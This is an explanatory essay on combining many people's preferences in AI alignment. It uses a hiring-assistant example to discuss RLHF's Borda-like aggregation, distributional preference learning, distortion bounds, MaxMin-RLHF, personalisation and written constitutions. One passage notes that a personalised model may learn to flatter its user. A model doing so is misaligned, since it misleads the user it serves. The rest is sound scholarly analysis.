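A single reliability score also misrepresents people who know more about some things than others. Suppose the manager picks the better applicant for 90% of sales jobs but only 60% of accounting jobs, and her colleague does the reverse. If the two kinds of job are equally common, each person is right 75% of the time. An assistant with one score per person would have no reason to prefer either, and would be right 75% of the time. If it asked the manager about salespeople and her colleague about accountants, it would be right 90% of the time.

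In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) describe this as a weakness of existing RLHF methods, which assume that all judgements come from the same distribution. They added teachers with specialised knowledge to an existing benchmark, measured how a leading algorithm performed and explored better ways to choose questions and teachers. Freedman and colleagues note that this earlier work picked the most reliable teacher without weighing what her answer would add against the cost of asking her.

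An assistant may not know in advance which experts give good advice on which cases. *Expertise Trees Resolve Knowledge Limitations in Collective Decision-Making* (2023) proposes dividing the cases into groups and learning separately in each group how to use the experts' advice. The system learns the groups from how its decisions turn out. The groups might depend on something the experts never consciously considered, such as a patient's sex, which can affect the quality of a doctor's advice as well as the treatment.

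This works if the system can see how its decisions turned out, but the firm never learns how the applicants it rejected would have performed. Without outcomes, the assistant would have to judge people's expertise by how often they agree with one another. It might then ignore a colleague who often disagrees, even if she knows more than the others or has different values.

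## Choosing between people whose values differ

A colleague who often disagrees with the manager may be just as careful and well informed as she is, but want something different. For example, he may object to her preferring applicants without children because she expects them to stay late. Measuring how reliable each is won't settle the dispute, because both choose accurately by their own standards.

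An assistant that learns only from the manager settles conflicts between her values and other people's in her favour, although other people bear most of the consequences. Applicants with children lose interviews, and the rest of the firm has to work with whoever she hires. She may even want to harm some of these people. Suppose Daniel, who once complained about her, applies for a job, and she marks him down because she wants him to suffer for complaining. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* defines spite for AI systems, but its definition fits her too because it includes vengefulness as well as a general wish to harm others. An assistant that learned her reward function perfectly would keep punishing Daniel on her behalf.

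### Learning a wish without adopting it

Stuart Russell argues that a machine should learn what each person wants without coming to want it too. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he proposes that the machine's objective should be to realise human preferences, which include Daniel's as well as the manager's. In Gardels's *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell responds to the charge that alignment means installing one set of values in a machine by calling it a mistake to put in values at all. He wants machines to predict which life each person would prefer, and thinks they could in principle keep a separate model for each of the billions of people on Earth.

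An assistant of this kind would predict that the manager would enjoy Daniel's rejection and Daniel would hate it, and it would take both into account. The simplest way to do this is to add up everyone's utilities. Russell points out that a machine that did so would follow Chinese preferences when its action affected only people in China, and American preferences when it affected only Americans. If an action affected both, some people's preferences would have to go unmet, whoever made the decision.

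Suppose rejecting Daniel counts as −5 for him and +2 for the manager. The total is −3, so the assistant doesn't reject him. If three of her friends share her grudge, the total becomes 4 × 2 − 5 = +3, and the assistant rejects him. Adding up preferences therefore protects people from malice only when few people are malicious or their feelings are weak.

Russell rejects that result in extreme cases. He says a person's right to life always outweighs someone else's religious belief that requires killing that person, and that this limits how much weight such beliefs can have. The AI researcher who blogs as TurnTrout reads Russell's book as also allowing machines to give less weight to motives such as envy.

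Giving spite a lower weight does not always protect its target. If the assistant counts spite at a tenth of its strength, each person's grudge against Daniel is worth 0.2, and 26 people with grudges outvote him. To protect him however many enemies he has, the assistant has to give spite no weight or limit its total weight.

Choosing either rule is a value judgement, and so is deciding which wishes count as malice. A woman who wants her attacker in prison may want revenge, justice or both. Someone who wants to earn more than his neighbours therefore wants them to earn less than he does. Observing people can reveal how strongly they hold these wishes, but not which wishes deserve weight. The assistant also sees only the mark against Daniel, which would look the same if the manager sincerely expected him to be disruptive.

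Russell's partial reply is that machines could resolve most moral dilemmas wrongly without causing a catastrophe, and that human survival is not a dilemma. This seems right about extinction, but it doesn't help Daniel.

### Adding people up

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that anyone who accepts a few conditions has to combine people's preferences by adding them up. Suppose the assistant ranks lotteries, such as a 70% chance of hiring A and a 30% chance of hiring B. Harsanyi's conditions are:

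- Each person's ranking of lotteries obeys the standard axioms of expected utility, so that a utility function u represents it.
- The assistant's ranking obeys the same axioms.
- If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the assistant. If at least one person prefers a lottery and nobody prefers the alternative, the assistant prefers it too.

The assistant must then rank lotteries by the expected value of

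W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ,

where each person's weight w is a positive number.

Because the assistant is indifferent between two options whenever everyone else is, W can depend only on people's utilities. A coin toss between two options gives each person the average of the two options' utilities, and under the axioms the value of W for the coin toss must also be the average of its values for the two options. W must therefore be a weighted sum of people's utilities, plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

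Each condition has its critics. The theorem assumes that people agree about the probabilities. When they don't, they can favor the same choice for incompatible reasons. The manager may want to hire A because she expects him to work quietly alone, while her colleague wants to hire him because he expects lively meetings. At least one of them is wrong, so their agreement is a poor reason to hire him. Peter Diamond, another economist, objected in 1967 to applying the axioms to the group's ranking. If two equally good applicants want one job, W is the same whether the firm picks one outright or tosses a coin, but many people think the coin toss is fairer. A defender can reply that if people care about fair treatment, their utilities should already include it.

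The unanimity condition also counts malicious preferences. Suppose the manager would enjoy having the assistant write an insult in a rejected applicant's file, where nobody else will ever read it. She prefers this and nobody is worse off, so the condition requires the assistant to prefer it too. Harsanyi later wanted to exclude sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that utilitarians base their morality on goodwill towards others, so they need not help anyone act on ill will. That is a reasonable moral position, but it doesn't follow from his theorem.

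The theorem also does not determine the weights. Multiplying a person's utilities by 10 leaves all her choices the same, and dividing her weight by 10 cancels the change. To give people equal weight, somebody first has to put their utilities on a common scale, which their comparisons do not provide. Suppose the manager picks X over Y 95% of the time and her colleague picks Y over X 73% of the time. If b is 1 for both, she prefers X by 2.9 and he prefers Y by 1, so X has the higher total. But the same choices also fit a b of 3 for her and 0.5 for him, in which case she prefers X by only 1 and he prefers Y by 2, so Y has the higher total.

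One common solution gives each person's favourite option a value of 1 and their least favourite a value of 0. A manager who hardly cares who gets the job then has as much influence as an applicant whose livelihood depends on it.

### What pooled training does with disagreement

Ordinary preference training never asks how to weigh people. It pools their comparisons and fits one reward model. Suppose 60% of a firm's managers rank X over Y over Z, and 40% rank Y over Z over X. Give each option 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second and 0 for a third, a voting rule called the Borda count. The average scores are

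X: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2

Y: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4

Z: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4.

Y wins, although a majority prefers X to Y.

A reward model trained on these managers' comparisons would also put Y first. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this holds in general if the data are unlimited, the training compares all pairs equally often, and the model can give each option any score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Training stops improving when, for every option,

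average observed win rate = average of σ(its score − the other option's score).

Here σ is the standard choice formula, and an option counts as tying with itself. The right-hand side rises with the option's score, so the option that wins more often on average must have the higher score. The average win rate is the Borda count on a different scale. In the example, Y beats X 40% of the time and Z 100% of the time, for an average of 70%, while X averages 60%. The fitted model gives Y a score 0.31 higher than X's, which predicts that 58% of managers would choose Y over X, although only 40% do.

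Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results. The rule favours options that many people find acceptable over options that some love and others hate. Whether this is a sensible compromise depends on how strongly people prefer one option to another, which the managers' rankings don't show. If the 60% see Y as nearly as good as X, they lose little when Y is chosen, and the minority are spared their last choice. If the 60% see Y as nearly as bad as Z, and the minority hardly care, X would have been better.

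The winner also depends on technical decisions that look harmless. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers take a majority vote on each pair before training. The model then ranks options by how many majority contests they win, which puts X first. Adding near-copies of an option can also change the winner. If three more applicants almost identical to Y apply, Y only ties with them, so Y's average win rate falls to 58% and X wins with 60%. This is likely to happen in practice because language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to options with many near-copies, but somebody has to define how similar two answers must be to count as near-copies.

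Siththaranjan and colleagues' theorem covers disagreement between people and other effects of *hidden context*, their term for anything that affects a judgement but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, her mood or the instructions she received. In their main example, a chatbot helps students apply to college, and most of its users have high incomes and prefer not to hear about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for poorer students. If 80% of users value a mention of the grant at −1 and the other 20% at +10, the average is +1.2. But 80% of comparisons go against mentioning it, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

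Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always rank options by their average value from such comparisons, no matter how many it uses. Pooled training ranks options correctly when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option. Otherwise it tends to underweight extreme preferences. This is bad for the poorer students, but it also limits the influence of a few people who hate Daniel. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

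Raters who understand the rule can exploit it. If the 60% falsely rank Z above Y, the scores become 1.2 for X, 1.0 for Z and 0.8 for Y, and X wins. If the minority then respond by falsely putting Z first, Z wins with 1.4, although the majority like it least. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example with ratings. Three people would honestly rate an answer 3, 6 and 6, for an average of 5. The first can lower the average to 4 by rating it 0. The median stays at 6 whatever she does, so using it removes her incentive to exaggerate, but under every reasonable voting rule people can sometimes gain by being dishonest.

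### Predicting a range of values

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy, *distributional preference learning*, trains a reward model to predict a range of values for each option instead of one score. One version gives each option a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and predicts

P(A chosen over B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(sA² + sB²)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. A wide range suggests that people's judgements of the option depend on something the model can't see.

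They tested it on a public dataset in which raters had judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They did not tell the model which standard applied to each pair. In one version of the method, the visible text accounted for 89% of the variation in value when the model trained only on the helpfulness judgements and 77% when it trained only on the harmlessness ones. This fell to 53% on the combined data, so the method detected that the data mixed two standards.

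Siththaranjan and colleagues then tested the reward models on prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of these prompts. The new models did slightly worse, at 30 to 32%, when the researchers compared answers by their average scores. When they used the bottom of each answer's range of scores instead, the better of the new models scored the harmful answer higher for only 13% of the prompts. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model. They did not train chatbots with these reward models.

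Scoring an option by the bottom of its range gives the most weight to whoever objects to it most. This works well when the objection is that an answer is dangerous. It would work badly for Daniel, because the manager's grudge would lower the bottom of his range and a cautious assistant would pass him over. The method can show that people disagree, but somebody still has to decide whose objection should count.

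### How much satisfaction can be lost

If comparisons can't identify the option with the highest average value, it matters how far short a learner might fall. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this by

distortion = best achievable average utility / average utility of the learned policy,

taking the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 2 means that people might get half of what they could have had. Gölz and colleagues assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, which supplies the common scale that comparisons lack, and that everyone is noisily rational with the same b.

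If each person makes a single comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(b/2) × (1 + exp(−b)) / (1 − exp(−b)),

which is 2.5 when b is 5 and 5.0 when b is 10. More careful teachers make the worst case worse, because their choices reveal less about how strongly they feel.

For example, suppose b is 5. About 39% of people value option A at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 61% value A at 0 and each of the many other options at 0.3. People then choose A over any alternative half the time, and they also split evenly between any two alternatives. Because every comparison is a tie, a learner can't identify A as the best option, even though its average value is 0.39 and each alternative's is 0.18. The distortion is about 2.1, and it approaches 2.5 as the majority's values shrink towards zero.

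Asking each person the same question twice would help here. People would repeat their answer 81% of the time when A was one of the options, but only 50% of the time otherwise, which would show that A divides people and the other options don't. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions, a learner can infer from two comparisons per person how many people of each type there are, and can then pursue any measure of welfare. The time people take to answer may also indicate how strongly they feel.

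RLHF does worse than the theoretical limit. When nothing holds the policy close to the first-stage model, RLHF's distortion is at least about b for large b, and at most the square of the limit (6.4 when b is 5). Gölz and colleagues proved that another method, Nash learning from human feedback, matches the limit exactly. It skips the single score and looks for a policy that no other policy would beat in more than half of comparisons. If people's majority preferences form a cycle, that policy is a random mixture of options. For the firm's managers it is X, which beats each rival 60% of the time, so the method with the best guarantee about average utility gives the minority their last choice every time.

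Keeping the trained model close to the first-stage model can make RLHF far worse. Suppose nearly everyone loves C, likes A slightly and has no use for B, while a tiny minority wants only B. Raters mostly see A or B next to C. Both usually lose, but B's few supporters can make it lose slightly less often than A, which gives it the higher score. If the first-stage model almost never produces C, and training isn't allowed to change that much, RLHF favors B over A even though nearly everyone prefers A. The distortion in such cases grows exponentially with b. The example requires raters to see a very different mix of answers from the one the model produces, and Gölz and colleagues don't know whether RLHF can fail this badly when the two mixes match.

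These are worst cases, so they do not measure how dissatisfied users of today's models are. They also leave out the problem of judging new answers from feedback on old ones. A reward model that has to do this with a restricted formula, such as a weighted sum of features, may violate even Harsanyi's unanimity condition. Halpern and colleagues describe how such a model can score one answer above another that every rater preferred.

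### Choosing a rule for combining people

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should deliberately choose a rule for combining feedback, drawing on social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. At present, they say, developers choose a rule implicitly when they pool the data. To show how much the rule matters, they give an example in which 23 voters rank three options, with 4 ranking them ABC, 4 ACB, 9 BCA, 4 CAB and 2 CBA.

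| Rule | How it works | Group ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Gives 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third | C, B, A |
| Instant runoff | Repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first places | A, B, C |
| Ranked pairs | Follows majority preferences, dropping the narrowest if they form a cycle | B, C, A |

Each rule picks a different winner from the same votes. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for turning people's rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can meet all four of these conditions: it works for all possible rankings, it respects unanimous preferences, it ranks any two options only by how people rank those two, and it doesn't make one person a dictator. Developers can therefore use social choice theory to see what they give up with each rule, but they still have to decide which rule to use.

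Conitzer and colleagues also recommend that developers decide openly who gives feedback. They suggest asking a jury about each question instead of one rater, and choosing raters who represent the people the system will affect. For the manager's assistant, this would mean asking applicants as well as staff. They also worry that when people's biases are corrected, those in charge might call feedback biased because it is inconvenient. A firm that didn't want to hear its staff's objections to the manager could dismiss them as resentment.

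One possible aim is to protect whoever does worst. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) takes this from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory. It learns a separate reward function for each group u and looks for the policy π that achieves

max over π of min over u of (average reward of π for group u),

minus the usual penalty for moving away from the first-stage model. Suppose the 60% of managers value X at 1, Y at 0.5 and Z at 0, while the 40% value Y at 1, Z at 0.5 and X at 0. Choosing Y every time gives the highest average, 0.70, but the larger group gets only 0.5. Choosing X a third of the time and Y the rest gives both groups 0.67. The average falls slightly, and nobody does as badly as before.

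This rule needs a common scale for comparing groups, and its results depend on who draws the groups. It also gives priority to people who are hard to please. If the manager and her friends form a group that is miserable whenever Daniel has a job, they may be the worst-off group, in which case the assistant would serve them first. An egalitarian who wants to avoid this has to exclude malicious preferences before applying the rule.

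### Giving each person their own model

Developers can avoid some of these choices by letting a system treat people differently. If half of a chatbot's users want one answer and half want another, a system that can tell the users apart satisfies everyone, while one that treats them all alike satisfies half of them on average.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, use information that chatbots already have about account holders, such as their settings and saved memories. Given a list of groups in advance, their method learns a policy that guarantees each group the same distortion limit that Nash learning guarantees only for the population as a whole. This is harder than training a separate model for each group because groups may overlap, and a person who belongs to several still receives a single answer. In a test on people's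 ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08 under the new method and 1.28 under Nash learning.

The gain depends on the members of each group wanting similar things. If group membership is unrelated to preferences, the guarantee is no better than before. Even a well-served group can include people who dislike what it gets. Coffee is also an easy case, because nobody else has to drink what a person orders.

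Full personalisation learns a reward function for every user. As Halpern and colleagues explain, nobody can collect enough data to train a separate model for each person, so these methods describe each user by a few numbers, such as her weights on reward components that all users share. The methods estimate these numbers from a handful of her choices.

Personalisation makes each user a single teacher again. The learner has to separate her values from her errors using less data than before, and it may learn to flatter her. Halpern and colleagues add that personalisation can narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe, and that some researchers want to limit it for this reason.

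Personalisation suits decisions that mainly affect the user, such as what film to watch. A personalised hiring assistant would leave parents and Daniel off the manager's shortlists and give her colleague different ones. Both would be satisfied, but the applicants left off would lose interviews. Russell's distinction applies here too. Separate models are enough when an action affects one group, but somebody still has to make the trade-offs when it affects several.

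Conitzer and colleagues consider a similar proposal, which is to build separate AI systems for groups that disagree. They compare this to diners who can't agree on a restaurant and split up. But a government may need one system for all its citizens, and systems with different goals may conflict with each other.

### Written principles

Developers can also write down how a system should behave and train it on the text. Anthropic's researchers introduced one version of this, Constitutional AI, in 2022. As Conitzer and colleagues describe it, a model repeatedly revises its own answers to fit principles drawn from a list. A model given some of the principles then compares pairs of answers, and its comparisons are used to train the reward model. Anthropic's researchers said they put together the first list in a fairly ad hoc way, for research purposes.

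Company staff still write most of these documents. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, with its employee Amanda Askell as the main author. OpenAI's staff write its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Both companies have also consulted the public. In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on them, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the result. In 2025 OpenAI compared the views of about 1,000 people from various countries with its Model Spec and changed some of the parts they disagreed with. In both exercises the company chose whom to ask and what to do with the answers.

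Written principles have an advantage over pooled comparisons because the people affected can read them and object. A rule that the assistant must ignore personal grudges protects Daniel however many enemies he has, and no one has to measure how much they hate him. The rule also overrules the manager openly, whereas a reward model would have learned her spite from her feedback, or other people's feedback would have outweighed it, without anyone noticing.

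But people disagree about principles as well as answers. Halpern and colleagues note that a constitution is made by combining people's views, and that somebody has to use discretion when its principles conflict. For example, "respect the manager's priorities" can conflict with "treat applicants fairly" when she asks for staff who can stay late. Conitzer and colleagues suggest treating principles as voters, each of which ranks the possible answers, and combining the rankings with a voting rule. The designers would still have to choose the rule, and the three rules in the table could again produce three different winners.

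The philosopher Iason Gabriel argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that the central task is to find fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs, rather than to discover which moral principles are true. He considers three ways of finding them: looking for principles that people already share for different reasons, asking what people would choose if they didn't know their own position in society, and combining their views by democratic methods.

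The manager and her colleague could try the second of these. If she did not know whether she would be the manager, a parent looking for work or Daniel, she would have a strong reason to forbid punishing people over personal grudges. She would gain little from keeping the right to do so and might lose a job because of someone else's grudge. She can see this while still disliking Daniel. The principle is still a value judgement, but she can accept it for her own reasons.

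Gabriel and Vafa Ghazavi give two reasons in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) for involving many people in the search for principles. Principles are legitimate only if the people they affect have a recognised right to speak about them, and no individual has sole access to the truth. They observe that published AI guidelines already converge on values such as transparency, fairness and privacy, but cite critics who say that experts dominate these statements and exclude other perspectives.

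People can also agree on a word but disagree about how it applies to particular cases. The manager, her colleague and the applicants would probably all endorse fairness. The manager may think it fair to prefer people who can stay late if she asks everyone the same question, while her colleague may think the question is unfair to parents. They could agree on a narrower principle, such as that the firm may require late hours only where the job needs them and must say so in the advertisement. The assistant could apply that rule without deciding which of them is right about fairness, but somebody would have to judge which jobs need late hours, and the manager should probably not make that judgment alone.
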